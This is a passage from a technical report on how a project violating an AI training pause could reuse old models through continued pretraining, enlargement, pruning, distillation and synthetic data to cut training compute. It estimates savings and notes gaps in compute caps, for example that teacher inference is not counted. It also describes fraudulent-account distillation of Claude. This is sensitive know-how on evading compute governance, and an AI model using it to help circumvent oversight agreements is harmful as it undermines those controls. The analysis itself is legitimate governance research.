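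The formula also implies that, after enough old training, new training stops helping. With the fitted constants, this would take more than 10^17 tokens of old training, about 3,000 times what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. The researchers expect the formula to break down long before that. Their largest models had 1 billion parameters, so the constants may not apply to a frontier model.

Long pretraining can also make a model respond less well to post-training. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* cites a 2025 finding of this kind by Springer and colleagues. In *EvoLM* (2025), researchers pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion to 320 billion tokens and gave them all the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Beyond a certain point, more pretraining hardly improved the final models and may have made some worse. General benchmark scores levelled off at around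 80 to 160 tokens per parameter.

Larger models seem to have more room to improve with further pretraining. In *EvoLM*, the 1-billion-parameter model still outperformed the 4-billion-parameter model on the test problems after 80 billion tokens of pretraining. After 160 billion tokens, the larger model scored 26.4% following fine-tuning, compared with 14.2% for the smaller one.

For larger models, the evidence comes from companies' own products, such as Composer 2. The effect did not prevent a useful upgrade in that case, but it may have made the upgrade more expensive than it would have been with a fresher base model.

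### Making an old model larger

A project that wants a much more capable model may need more parameters than the checkpoint has. OpenAI's surgery on OpenAI Five enlarged the network while keeping its behaviour almost unchanged, and most later methods have the same aim. Mallik and colleagues found that the behaviour doesn't need to be preserved. Their method multiplies the old weights by 0.4, fills the added space with zeros, and adds noise to all the weights. The enlarged model is worse at first but recovers within a few training steps, and it ended with a lower loss than one enlarged with the older Net2Net method.

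Researchers compared enlarged models with fresh ones of up to 1.2 billion parameters, leaving out the training that had produced the old weights. Doubling the size was the most reliable choice. When a model was enlarged further, the old weights made up less of it and the advantage shrank, and past some limit a fresh start was at least as good. The advantage also faded with longer training, and was clearest at 20 tokens per parameter or fewer. Frontier developers train for much longer than that. DeepSeek used 400 tokens per active parameter for V3, so a developer violating the pause who doubled a model's size and trained it at a similar ratio might gain little from the old weights.

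Other researchers add layers instead of widening them. *LESA* (2025) presents a way to learn suitable weights for the extra layers. Training on the same data took 45.6 hours with this method, 40% less than the 75.6 hours it took with an earlier method called SOLAR. This compares two ways of enlarging a model, so it does not measure how much time either saves over training from scratch.

Developers can also "upcycle" a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, into a mixture of experts. They copy a layer several times to make the experts and add a new router that decides which experts handle each token. *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts* (2024) reports that DeepSeek and the makers of Qwen have used upcycling, but that there was no well-known recipe at the time for models above 1 billion parameters. Upcycling seems to saturate as other kinds of reuse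 do, so a dense model with very long pretraining would benefit less.

The largest models that a violator could download today, such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, are already mixtures of experts. The work by Wang and colleagues is more relevant to these models, since theirs were mixtures of experts from the start.

The method copies layers and experts, and the result depends on where the copied layers go. In a well-trained model, weights tend to get larger from the early layers to the later ones. Stacking a second copy of the whole model on top of the first puts an early layer directly after a late one. In the 3-billion-parameter test model, this made the size of the weights drop by about ten times the usual difference between neighbouring layers, and the new training had to repair the drop. Placing each copied layer next to its original avoids this. The copied experts need added noise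 of about 1% of the normal variation in the weights, because identical experts would receive identical corrections and never specialise.

Wang and colleagues also compared enlarging a trained model with training a larger one from scratch, with total compute held equal and the old training included in the total. In tests with the smaller model, enlarging it worked about as well as training the larger model from the start, or slightly better. If that holds in general, a FLOP of old training is about as useful as a FLOP of new training.

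This seems to conflict with *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, in which fresh models eventually overtook enlarged 1-billion-parameter models even though the comparison left out the compute used for the old training. The most likely explanation is the length of the new training. An enlarged checkpoint keeps most of its head start in a short run, but a long run gives a fresh model time to catch up. A violator who wanted a model far better than the old one would need a long run.

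## Minitron and Apple's scaling law: distilling an old model into a new one

Continued pretraining and enlargement both start from the old model's weights, so the new model keeps much of the old design. Distillation leaves more freedom to change the design, because the new model (the student) only has to imitate the old one (the teacher). The student can start from random weights, from another checkpoint or from a cut-down copy of the teacher, and the compute required depends heavily on this choice.

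### Matching the teacher's probabilities

In ordinary pretraining, the text supplies one correct token at each position. If a sentence reads "The soup was too hot", training raises the probability of "hot" after "too" and lowers the probability of every other token, including "salty", which would have made just as much sense. In distillation, the developer runs the old model, called the teacher, on the same text and trains the new model, called the student, to match the teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens. If the teacher gives "hot" 50%, "salty" 30% and "cold" 20%, the student learns from one position what it would otherwise have to learn from many similar sentences.

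The student's training reduces the distance between the two sets of probabilities, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

distillation loss = sum over all tokens of *q* × ln(*q* / *p*)

Here *q* is the teacher's probability for a token and *p* is the student's. A student that gave the three words 20%, 20% and 60% would have a loss of 0.36, and one that matched the teacher exactly would have a loss of zero. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, combine this with the ordinary loss on the text:

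total loss = (1 − *α*) × text loss + *α* × distillation loss

They found that the best *α* was usually below 1, so the real text still helped, and was lower for weaker teachers.

Storing a teacher's probabilities for 100,000 or more tokens at every position takes a lot of space. For one of the models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia used only the teacher's 128 most likely tokens, plus one entry for all the rest. Even these shorter lists would take roughly 700 terabytes for a trillion tokens of text, at five or six bytes per entry. The weights of a trillion-parameter teacher take 2 terabytes, so it is easier to keep the weights and run the teacher again.

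"Distillation" can also mean training on text that the teacher generated, as DeepSeek did when it trained V3 on the output of an early R1 model. The student then gets only the token the teacher chose at each position, which is less informative than the teacher's full probabilities. But this method doesn't require access to those probabilities, and it works even when the teacher and student split text into different tokens, which basic probability matching does not allow.

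### How Nvidia made small models from a large one

Nvidia's Minitron project combined distillation with pruning, which removes parts of a trained network. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) cut a model with 15 billion parameters down to versions with 8 billion and 4 billion. They ran 1,024 samples of text through the large model, recorded how strongly each part responded, and removed the parts that responded least. They tried 33 shapes for the smaller models, training each on 1.8 billion tokens, then trained the best ones on 94 billion tokens with the original model as teacher.

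Nvidia had trained its previous 8-billion-parameter model from scratch on 3.8 trillion tokens, 40 times as many as it used for the pruned model. The previous model scored 54.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and the pruned one scored 63.8%. Pruning and distillation don't account for the whole difference, because the previous model also had older training text and an older design. A test of several ways to train the 4-billion-parameter model gives a better comparison. Random guessing scores about 25% on both benchmarks.

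| Starting point | Training | Tokens | HellaSwag (common sense) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Ordinary | 150 billion | 46.2 | 24.4 |
| Random weights | Ordinary | 400 billion | 48.2 | 26.2 |
| Pruned from the 15-billion model | Ordinary | 150 billion | 50.9 | 24.6 |
| Pruned from the 15-billion model | Distillation | 100 billion | 51.0 | 37.8 |
| Pruned from the 8-billion model | Distillation | 100 billion | 52.0 | 42.5 |

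The inherited weights alone improved the student's performance on common sense, but improving its performance on the exam also required distillation from the teacher. The student also did better when Nvidia cut the model down in two steps instead of one.

The compute saving for the whole family is much smaller than 40-fold, because somebody has to train the large model first. Muralidharan and colleagues put the compute for one training step at 4.4, 2.5 and 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP for the three sizes. Training all three from scratch therefore takes 8.1 × 10^17 FLOP per step. If the two smaller models need only a fortieth as many steps, the total falls to 4.4 + 0.06 + 0.03, or about 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP, a 1.8-fold reduction.

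A violator who already has the large model needs to train only the two small ones, which takes 0.09 units instead of 3.7. That saves 97.5%, or about 94% once running the teacher and testing the 33 shapes are included. Both students are smaller than the teacher and mostly worse, so a project that only pruned its old models would get models that need less compute to run but have no new abilities. These could still help it, since reinforcement learning requires a model to generate enormous numbers of attempts.

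### Later versions of the method

A company can also do this with a model it didn't train. In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024), Nvidia cut Meta's Llama 3.1 from 8 billion parameters to about 4 billion. Before distilling, Nvidia trained the teacher further on Nvidia's own text, a step it called teacher correction. *UniComp* (2026) estimates that teacher correction and distillation together took 120 to 140 hours on about 256 H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that is about $60,000 to $70,000. The estimate assumes a particular training speed, and a slower cluster would cost more.

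Nvidia also applied the method to a larger base model, reducing it from 56 billion parameters to 47 billion with 63 billion tokens of training, according to *Nemotron-H* (2025). In *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), Nvidia pruned a 12-billion-parameter reasoning model that had already been through post-training, so a violator need not go back to the base model and repeat that stage.

Taghibakhshi, Sreenivas and colleagues (*Nemotron Elastic*, 2025) trained 9-billion and 6-billion-parameter versions inside a 12-billion-parameter model at the same time. This took 110 billion tokens, which they describe as 360 times less than training from scratch, a reduction in tokens rather than compute. That factor implies about 40 trillion tokens for two separate runs. Elsewhere the paper puts the reduction at up to 40 times.

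Nvidia's training of its latest models is closer to what a violator would want to do, because it reused an old model without shrinking it. To make Nemotron 3.5 Super, Nvidia took the base model of its predecessor, Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. It then distilled this model for a trillion tokens from Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has about 4.6 times as many active parameters. Nvidia started at the lowest learning rate from the old model's training and raised it slowly, to avoid damaging what the model had already learned.

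Training the student on those tokens took about 7 × 10^22 FLOP by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. Running the teacher takes only two of those six operations and adds about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The total of 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP is well under the 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. More than half of the total went into running the teacher, which a cap on training compute might not count.

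### Pruned models against fresh ones

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, tested how much of the benefit comes from the inherited weights. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, pruned it by half in various ways, and retrained the pruned models on 50 billion more, using ordinary training with no teacher. For comparison, they trained models of the same shapes from random weights, either on the same 50 billion tokens or on all 250 billion. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks.

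| What they removed | Pruned, 50 billion new tokens | Random weights, 50 billion | Random weights, 250 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers (Minitron depth) | 64.4 | 60.7 | 66.2 |
| Width of every layer (Minitron width) | 66.3 | 59.9 | 67.5 |
| Feed-forward channels and attention heads (FLAP) | 66.5 | 57.7 | 65.1 |
| Individual weights (Wanda) | 68.1 | 61.6 | 67.2 |

For someone who already has the large model, pruning saved roughly 80% of the new training tokens, a little less with the two Minitron methods and a little more with the others. Removing individual weights worked best, but it hardly speeds up the model on ordinary hardware.

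The advantage shrank as training went on and as Xu and colleagues pruned more heavily, and it nearly disappeared when they removed 81% of the parameters. That fits the Minitron test, in which a model missing 73% of its parameters did no better than chance on MMLU until Nvidia added the teacher.

The comparison changes for someone who must also train the large model. A fresh model trained on all 250 billion tokens did about as well as the pruned version. Because it was small from the start, it took about 40% less compute than the large model and its pruned version together.

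### Apple's scaling law

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) examined the same choice for distillation in a large set of experiments at Apple. Their teachers and students had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens. They fixed the teacher and varied the student's size and training in one set of runs, then fixed the student and varied the teacher in another. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, so that learning from the real text as well could not confuse the results.

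One finding simplifies the whole problem. A teacher's size and training affected the student's loss only through the teacher's own loss. Writing *T* for that loss and *P* for the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training, they fitted this law:

student loss = *T* + *T*^(−*c*₀) × [1 + (*T* / (*d* × *P*))^(1/*f*)]^(−*c*₁*f*) × (*A* / *N*^*α* + *B* / *D*^*β*)^*γ*

*N* is the number of parameters in the student and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. The other symbols are constants, and this *α* is not the mixing weight above. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains longer, so the student's loss approaches the teacher's. The middle factors grow when the teacher is much better than the student. A better teacher therefore has a lower *T* but is harder for the student to imitate, and past some point improving the teacher raises the student's loss. Researchers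 call this the capacity gap. The law predicted losses to within about 1%, including for models stronger than those used to fit it.

Whether distillation pays depends on what has to be bought. In the simplest form, the cost is:

FLOP = 6 × *N* × *D* + 2 × *N*ₜ × *D* + 6 × *N*ₜ × *D*ₜ

The first term is the compute for training the student, the second for running the teacher (with *N*ₜ parameters) on the student's text, and the third for training the teacher on *D*ₜ tokens. Busbridge and colleagues found that if the teacher has to be trained just for one student, ordinary training always gives a better student for the same compute. If a teacher already exists, distillation gives a better student up to some level of compute, which rises with the size of the student. Beyond that level, ordinary training matches distillation.

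If a developer keeps a model through a pause to use as a teacher, the third term, the compute for training the teacher, was used before the agreement began. Suppose the student has as many active parameters as the teacher and trains on as many tokens. Distillation then takes 14 units of compute with all three terms and 8 without the third, compared with 6 for ordinary training. A violator who still has the teacher therefore saves compute if its help reduces the tokens needed by more than a quarter. If the teacher had been destroyed, the violator would have to train another one first, and a violator who wanted only one new model would use less compute by training it directly on text.

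### Whether a student can surpass its teacher

A breakout requires a model better than the old one. Under Apple's law, a student can approach its teacher's loss but never beat it, because everything the law adds to that loss is positive. Yet in some of Apple's own experiments, the student reached a lower loss than its teacher. The law's error of about 1% allows for a small lead, but the law can't be used to predict how large a lead to expect.

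Lu and Liu trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, then used it to teach a second model of the same size on the same number of tokens. The student did modestly better than an identical model trained without a teacher, by 1.0% on text like its training text, 3.5% on other text and 1.5% on benchmarks. The teacher had also been trained without a teacher, so the student in effect outperformed it.

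Nvidia's results are similar for students of equal size and worse for smaller ones. In *Star Elastic*, Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues (2026) retrained a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model together with two smaller versions nested inside it. The full-size student beat its teacher on five of nine scores, mostly by narrow margins. The 23-billion version beat the teacher on one score and tied on another, and the 12-billion version beat it on none. The pruned 8-billion Minitron model beat its 15-billion teacher on two of nine tests, including school mathematics (51.3% to 48.5%).

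A violator would more likely use an old model to teach a larger one. Lu and Liu also tested this, using students with 8 billion parameters. All teachers and students trained on 50 billion tokens, and the table shows how much better or worse each student did than the same model trained without a teacher.

| Teacher's parameters | Loss-based score on similar text | The same on other text | Benchmarks |
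|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | −3.2% | +1.4% | −0.3% |
| 1.7 billion | −1.9% | +3.4% | +0.6% |
| 3.8 billion | −0.6% | +4.8% | +1.8% |
| 8.0 billion | +0.8% | +7.1% | +3.1% |

These students were larger than their teachers and would have outperformed them anyway, so the useful measure is how much training the teacher replaced. With the 3.8-billion-parameter teacher, the student did about as well on text unlike its training text as an 8-billion-parameter model trained without a teacher would after 73 billion tokens. On benchmarks, the equivalent was 65 billion. Running the teacher added 16% to the compute, equivalent to 8 billion tokens. The old model therefore saved roughly 10% to 20% of the compute by those two measures, but on text like the training text, running it took more compute than it saved. These figures are rough interpolations from single small-scale runs, but the savings are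 far smaller than those from pruning, where the student inherits weights and the target is something the old model can already do.

In the clearest cases of students outperforming their teachers, the student also learned from another source. After post-training, Nemotron 3.5 Super scored 51.78% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of difficult software tasks, and beat the much larger Nemotron 3 Ultra, the teacher for its base model. But Nvidia had also trained it on 65 billion tokens of code repositories, build logs and agents' work. In a controlled test, that stage alone raised its score on an easier software benchmark from 48.4% to 61.8%. Nvidia did not train the same model without distillation, so the teacher's contribution is unknown. Agarwal and colleagues' Atari agent also overtook its teacher as it moved from imitation to learning from the game score.

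Several teachers can also give one student a wider range of skills than any of them has. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia trained specialised teachers and combined their skills through multi-teacher on-policy distillation. "On-policy" means that the student generates its own attempts. The teachers supply target probabilities, so the student gets a correction at every token rather than Ord's single bit per attempt. A project with old reasoning models could pass their skills to a new base model without repeating most of the reinforcement learning. Going beyond those skills would still require new training.

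A hidden project with few chips might have the opposite problem, a frontier teacher far too strong for the small student it can train. In Lu and Liu's tests, an 8-billion-parameter teacher improved a 1.7-billion-parameter student's benchmark scores by 4.3% when the teacher had trained on 30 billion tokens, but by only 2.8% when it had trained on 300 billion. Benchmark averages are noisy, and the longer-trained teacher was better on unfamiliar text. Still, the result gives some reason to keep intermediate checkpoints and smaller models as well as the best one. Nvidia avoids too wide a gap by using the next-larger model as the teacher for each Nemotron 3.5 model.

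### Buying answers through an interface

A project without the weights could still train on answers from a model its owner keeps available. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies did this with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, and says they targeted abilities such as coding, tool use and reasoning. These are one company's accusations against its competitors, and Lichtenberg (2026) presents them as such in *Fortune*.

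The 16 million exchanges would total 160 billion tokens even if they averaged a generous 10,000 tokens each. Nvidia used a trillion tokens for each Nemotron 3.5 model, with probabilities for 128 alternatives at every position. A buyer of answers also can't prune the teacher or start from its weights, and may not see how it reasoned, while someone with the weights can read whatever the model writes before its answer. Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning in a later phase.

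The buyer also depends on the seller. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to individual researchers, and it bans the accounts it catches, but resellers replace them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. During a pause there would be no new model to move to, and the old model's owner could watch for this kind of use or shut off access. A project that runs the weights on its own chips creates no customer traffic to inspect.

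## Phi-4 and rewritten web text: old models as a source of training data

Text written by an old model is easier to reuse than the model's weights, because it can train a new model of any design and stays usable after the old model is gone. Developers also need it because human writing is running short. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute used for pretraining quadruples.

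An old model can write new lessons and exercises, or rewrite documents that people wrote. It can also attempt problems many times while a separate check discards the failed attempts. The method affects how much the text costs to produce and how likely the new model is to be better than the old one.

### New material for Phi-4

Microsoft's Phi-4 is a model with 14 billion parameters that learned largely from synthetic text. As Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, explain, the researchers took short passages from web pages, books and code, then prompted a model to turn them into exercises, discussions and worked reasoning. In some cases a model criticised its own draft and revised it. The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-4o. Pretraining used about 10 trillion tokens in this mixture:

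| Source | Share of training | Different tokens | Passes through them |
|---|---|---|---|
| New synthetic text | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Rewritten web text | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Web text | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Code | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Books, papers and similar | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

Microsoft repeated the synthetic text so often because of an experiment with smaller training runs. At each model size, the researchers trained two models on the same number of tokens, using the same stock of synthetic text. One model saw the synthetic text 4 times and the other 12 times, and fresh web text made up the rest. The models with 12 passes scored higher on the MMLU exam, so the eight extra passes improved scores more than the same amount of fresh web text did.

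Synthetic text was a poor source of facts, however. Microsoft trained a 13-billion-parameter model only on synthetic text and compared it with an earlier Phi model. The synthetic-only model scored 12.1 points higher on a programming test but 14.8 points lower on a trivia test. When half of the training text was rewritten web pages, the trivia score was 7.7 points lower than the earlier model's.

The finished Phi-4 had a similar profile. It beat GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions (56.1% to 50.6%) and competition mathematics (80.4% to 74.6%), but scored only 3.0% to GPT-4o's 39.4% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. Some of that gap is due to Phi-4's small size, which limits how many facts it can store. Its mathematical skill seems real, because it also did well on contests held after Microsoft had finished collecting the training data.

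### Rewriting existing text

Rewriting keeps the content of a human document and changes its form. Moonshot tested this by training an early checkpoint of Kimi K2 on encyclopedia text. According to *Kimi K2*, accuracy on SimpleQA was 23.8% after ten passes through the original text, 27.4% after ten passes through a single rewritten version, and 28.9% after one pass through ten different rewritten versions. The amount of training was about the same each time, so the test shows a gain in accuracy but not how many tokens rewriting could save. A single rewrite provided 70% of the gain with a tenth of the rewriting, which may be why Moonshot rewrote each collection at most twice in practice.

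In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues generated over a trillion tokens to compare many ways of rewriting web pages. For each method, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, usually half rewritten and half original, and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks. A model trained on DCLM, the best ordinary web collection, averaged 13.8. Turning pages into mathematical word problems gave 15.3, and the best combination of format and rewriter reached 17.2. Most older methods, such as summarising a page or imitating Wikipedia's style, did no better than DCLM.

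The size of the rewriting model hardly mattered above about 1 billion parameters. Google's Gemma 3 produced better training text at 1 billion parameters than at 27 billion (15.3 against 14.8). Models of up to 6.2 billion parameters trained on the rewritten text also gained little or nothing from rewriters above 1 billion. A violator who only wanted to rewrite web pages would therefore have little use for an old frontier model.

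Researchers disagree about how good the original text has to be. In *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026), rewriting good Portuguese text raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score by 3.4 points, while rewriting poor text raised it by only 0.5. Niklaus and colleagues found that poor pages became useful once rewritten, provided the other half of the training text was good. Training on this mix gave better results than training on the good text alone.

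### What the text costs and how much it helps

Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, a third of the compute needed to train on it. Generating a trillion tokens with a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, would take 2 × 37 billion × 1 trillion, or 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP. Rewriting takes about twice as much, because the model must also process the original text.

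OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, but if a model like DeepSeek-V3 had written Phi-4's 580 billion tokens of new and rewritten text, it would have used 4.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about 5% of the 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP used to pretrain Phi-4. Reading the originals, revising drafts and discarding failures would increase that figure, perhaps severalfold.

A small rewriter needs far less compute. Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, to produce a public dataset of 486 billion tokens. By the same rule, reading and writing the text took 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP. This is below even the 10^22 FLOP threshold for monitoring in the draft by Scher and colleagues, which applies to training and not to generating text.

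The work took about 14,700 hours on H100 chips, which costs roughly $29,000 at $2 an hour. Generation uses chips less efficiently than training does, so FLOP counts understate its cost. Each chip did less than a fifth as many useful operations per second as DeepSeek's chips did while training V3.

In small experiments the cost of rewriting can still be large relative to training. When SmolLM2 rewrote half of the text for a 1.2-billion-parameter student, the rewriting added nearly 50% to the student's training compute. Comparing students at equal numbers of tokens, as Niklaus and colleagues did, hides this. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, include it:

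total FLOP = 6 × *N* × *D* + 4 × *N*ᵣ × *R* × *D*

*N* is the number of parameters in the student, *D* the number of tokens it trains on, *N*ᵣ the number of parameters in the rewriter and *R* the rewritten share of the text. They found that the best share rose with the compute budget, from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32% at 10^22 FLOP. At the larger budget they trained a 22-billion-parameter model, and rewriting added less than 2% to the compute.

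With 32% rewritten text, that model's average error on 16 kinds of text was 7% lower than with web text alone. The error fell by 37% on programming languages but by only about 1% on Wikipedia, and it rose very slightly on two collections of web pages. SmolLM2, the rewriter, had trained on much more code than the web text contained, so some of the benefit came from its existing knowledge. Roberts and colleagues' result contradicts an earlier projection, which they cite, that paraphrasing would stop helping above 7 billion parameters.

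The largest claimed savings come from fully synthetic text. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a collection of almost 80 billion tokens that models generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. A 600-million-parameter model trained on it scored 11 to 17 points higher than models trained with the same compute on Wikipedia or educational documents. It also came within 5 points of Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B on multiple-choice tests after training on at least 80 times fewer tokens.

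Niklaus and colleagues got a very different result with SYNTH. Their model trained on it averaged 10.0, well below the 13.8 from DCLM. SYNTH consists largely of questions and answers, and their tests did not require the model to answer in a set format, so SYNTH's advantage may depend heavily on the kind of test. The 80-fold figure is therefore a poor guide to what a violator would save.

### Attempts that a checker filters

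Some tasks have answers that a computer can check. *Kimi K2* gives mathematics and competition programming as examples, and writing a research report as a task that usually lacks such a check. For checkable tasks, a developer can have an old model try each problem many times, keep the attempts that pass, and train a new model on those.

Abdin and colleagues describe a competition problem that GPT-4o solved in 31% of its attempts. In eight independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.69^8, or about 95%. A new model trained on the successful attempts could solve such problems much more reliably. It could then occasionally solve harder ones, and the developer could repeat the process.

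At a success rate of *p*, the old model makes 1/*p* attempts on average for each correct solution. If the two models have equally many active parameters and the attempts are equally long, writing the attempts takes 1/(3*p*) times as much compute as training once on the correct one. The two amounts are about equal at a success rate of 31%, but writing takes 33 times as much at 1%. The harder problems, from which a strong model has the most to learn, therefore take the most compute.

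DeepSeek made R1's training examples this way, from attempts by R1-Zero. Someone who had V3's base and the finished examples could in principle skip both training R1-Zero and generating the examples, which together took 72% of R1's GPU-hours. DeepSeek did not train a comparison model on human solutions, so nobody knows how much the filtered examples saved compared with ordinary data.

Developers can use a weaker check when no answer key exists. For some of Phi-4's questions, Microsoft generated several answers and treated the most common one as correct. It discarded questions as too easy if every answer agreed, and as too hard or ambiguous if the answers were entirely inconsistent. A mistake the model makes most of the time would pass this check.

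### Model collapse

Shumailov and colleagues warned in 2024 of model collapse, in which models get worse if each one trains on the output of the one before. Errors accumulate, and rare material disappears first. Suppose one document in a million concerns some obscure subject, and a model writes about it exactly that often. A sample of a million of the model's documents has a 37% chance of containing nothing on the subject. A successor trained only on such a sample cannot learn the subject, and neither can any later model in the chain.

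Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that collapse depends on discarding the human text. If developers keep it and add each generation's output to it, the rare documents remain in the training text and the errors stay limited.

Experiments with a single generation also favour mixtures. In tests by Niklaus and colleagues, models trained only on rewritten tutorials scored 12.3, while those trained on an even mix of tutorials and original pages scored 14.3. For mathematical word problems the difference was only 0.1. Variety in the rewritten text mattered more than tidiness. The rewriter Qwen 3 followed the instructions perfectly in a sample of 1,000 outputs, but in a larger sample three-quarters of its texts opened with the same word. SmolLM2 finished only 68% of its solutions, yet models trained on its more varied text performed better.

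Model collapse is unlikely to be a serious obstacle, because a violator would need only one or two generations of synthetic text and could keep a large store of human writing.

### Whether the new model can surpass the old one

A new model trained on an old model's checked answers can surpass the old one, because the check adds information the old model lacks about which of its answers are right. Plain rewriting can make knowledge easier to learn but mostly cannot add to it, because a rewritten page contains what was in the original and what the rewriting model had already learned, including any mistakes.

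Even so, a model trained on rewritten text can outperform the model that rewrote it. The 22-billion-parameter model that Roberts and colleagues trained predicted 10 of the 16 kinds of text better than SmolLM2, the rewriter, after using about a tenth of SmolLM2's training compute. But a model of the same size trained only on web text beat SmolLM2 on 6 of the 16, so much of the larger model's advantage over SmolLM2 came from its size and the human text.

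Roberts and colleagues also tested rewriting with almost no help from a stronger model. They trained a rewriter on 5 billion tokens of web text and only 7 million tokens of examples from a stronger model, then had it rewrite the same web text for a student model of equal size. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, students trained on a mixture of original and rewritten text did better than students trained repeatedly on the originals alone. Rewriting helped the students learn more from the same human text, but that text still limited what they could learn.

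Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay on whether AI could rapidly improve itself by automating AI research, also discusses human knowledge as a limit. Developers have so far improved their data mostly by extracting what people already know. They filter out bad text, pay experts for demonstrations and have models rebuild existing software. There is nothing left to extract beyond the level of the best experts, so AI would have to construct better data itself, which would take time and compute.

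Forethought expects data limits to slow progress but not stop it, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. Experts already build training tasks that they could not do themselves. In the essay's example, data limits lengthen one step from four months to six and the next from one month to one and a half. Both steps take 50% longer, so progress still accelerates. Forethought would be surprised if data limits more than doubled the total time.

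The argument depends on each step being delayed equally. If answers become harder to check as the problems get harder, each step would be delayed more than the last. The essay also assumes an AI company with a large data centre. A hidden project would have to run its attempts and checks on far fewer chips.

The essay describes another limit, which might affect a violator less. Today's models understand current AI methods partly because people have written millions of posts and programs about them, and a newly invented method has no such literature. A project that only wanted to push known methods further could postpone that problem.

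### Text stored before a pause

A project could generate all this text before a pause and keep it, and much of it is already public. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a university in Abu Dhabi, reports generating roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pretraining and publishing 21.6 terabytes of training data, along with the code that produced it. The published data takes up only about one and a half times as much storage as the full training state of a trillion-parameter model.

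Other developers already train on such collections. About 70% of the 12.5 trillion tokens used to train *Motif 3* (2026) came from data that Nvidia had published. A project that starts from random weights can also use this data, as well as the synthetic text used to train Trinity Large, so an old checkpoint can save a smaller share of the cost.

If a violator lost both the rewritten text and every existing model, the setback to rewriting would be modest, because the violator could train a new rewriter similar to SmolLM2. SmolLM2 took about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train, about 3% of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

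Filtered solutions give a stronger reason to keep the weights, because a stored collection covers only the problems that someone chose before the pause, at a difficulty the models of that time could manage. Generating solutions to new problems requires a capable model. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes developers using stronger open models, alongside their own, to generate new synthetic text for their latest model. A project with only stored text would have to train a model on that text before it could do the same.

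## Magic and Mirendil: how cheap training from scratch has become

A project that starts from old weights avoids the cost of repeating their training, so the weights are worth less when that training gets cheaper. In the autumn of 2026, two small companies, Magic and Mirendil, published results suggesting that training from scratch has become very cheap.

### Matching DeepSeek V4-Pro for half a million dollars

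Magic wants to build AI that writes software and does AI research. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that Magic matched DeepSeek V4-Pro's base model using about 50 times fewer FLOP. The run used roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of what OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-3 in 2020, and cost around $0.5 million. A run ten times larger cost about $4 million and produced a model that predicted text better than every open base model. Magic estimates that reaching the same level with DeepSeek's recipe would cost over $100 million.

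"Matched" means the two models predict unseen text equally well. Magic measured this in bits per byte, the pretraining loss computed with base-2 logarithms and averaged over bytes instead of tokens. Averaging over bytes makes the comparison fair between models that split text into different tokens. A model that scores 0.2 could in principle compress 1,000 bytes of text into 25. Magic tested the models on its own code, private code it acquired from other start-ups, and recent research papers with few citations. It also had Kimi K3 write step-by-step solutions to private mathematics problems and kept the correct ones. It removed test documents that overlapped with its training data.

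| Test text | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Magic, about $0.5 million | Magic, about $4 million | V4-Pro's compute ÷ Magic's for the same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 0.202 | 0.202 | 0.194 | 48 |
| Research papers, all subjects | 0.404 | 0.407 | 0.383 | 45 |
| Computer science papers | 0.437 | 0.425 | 0.400 | 120 |
| Physics papers | 0.422 | 0.431 | 0.406 | 29 |
| Mathematics papers | 0.354 | 0.367 | 0.342 | 21 |
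| Solutions to mathematics problems | 0.678 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 127 |

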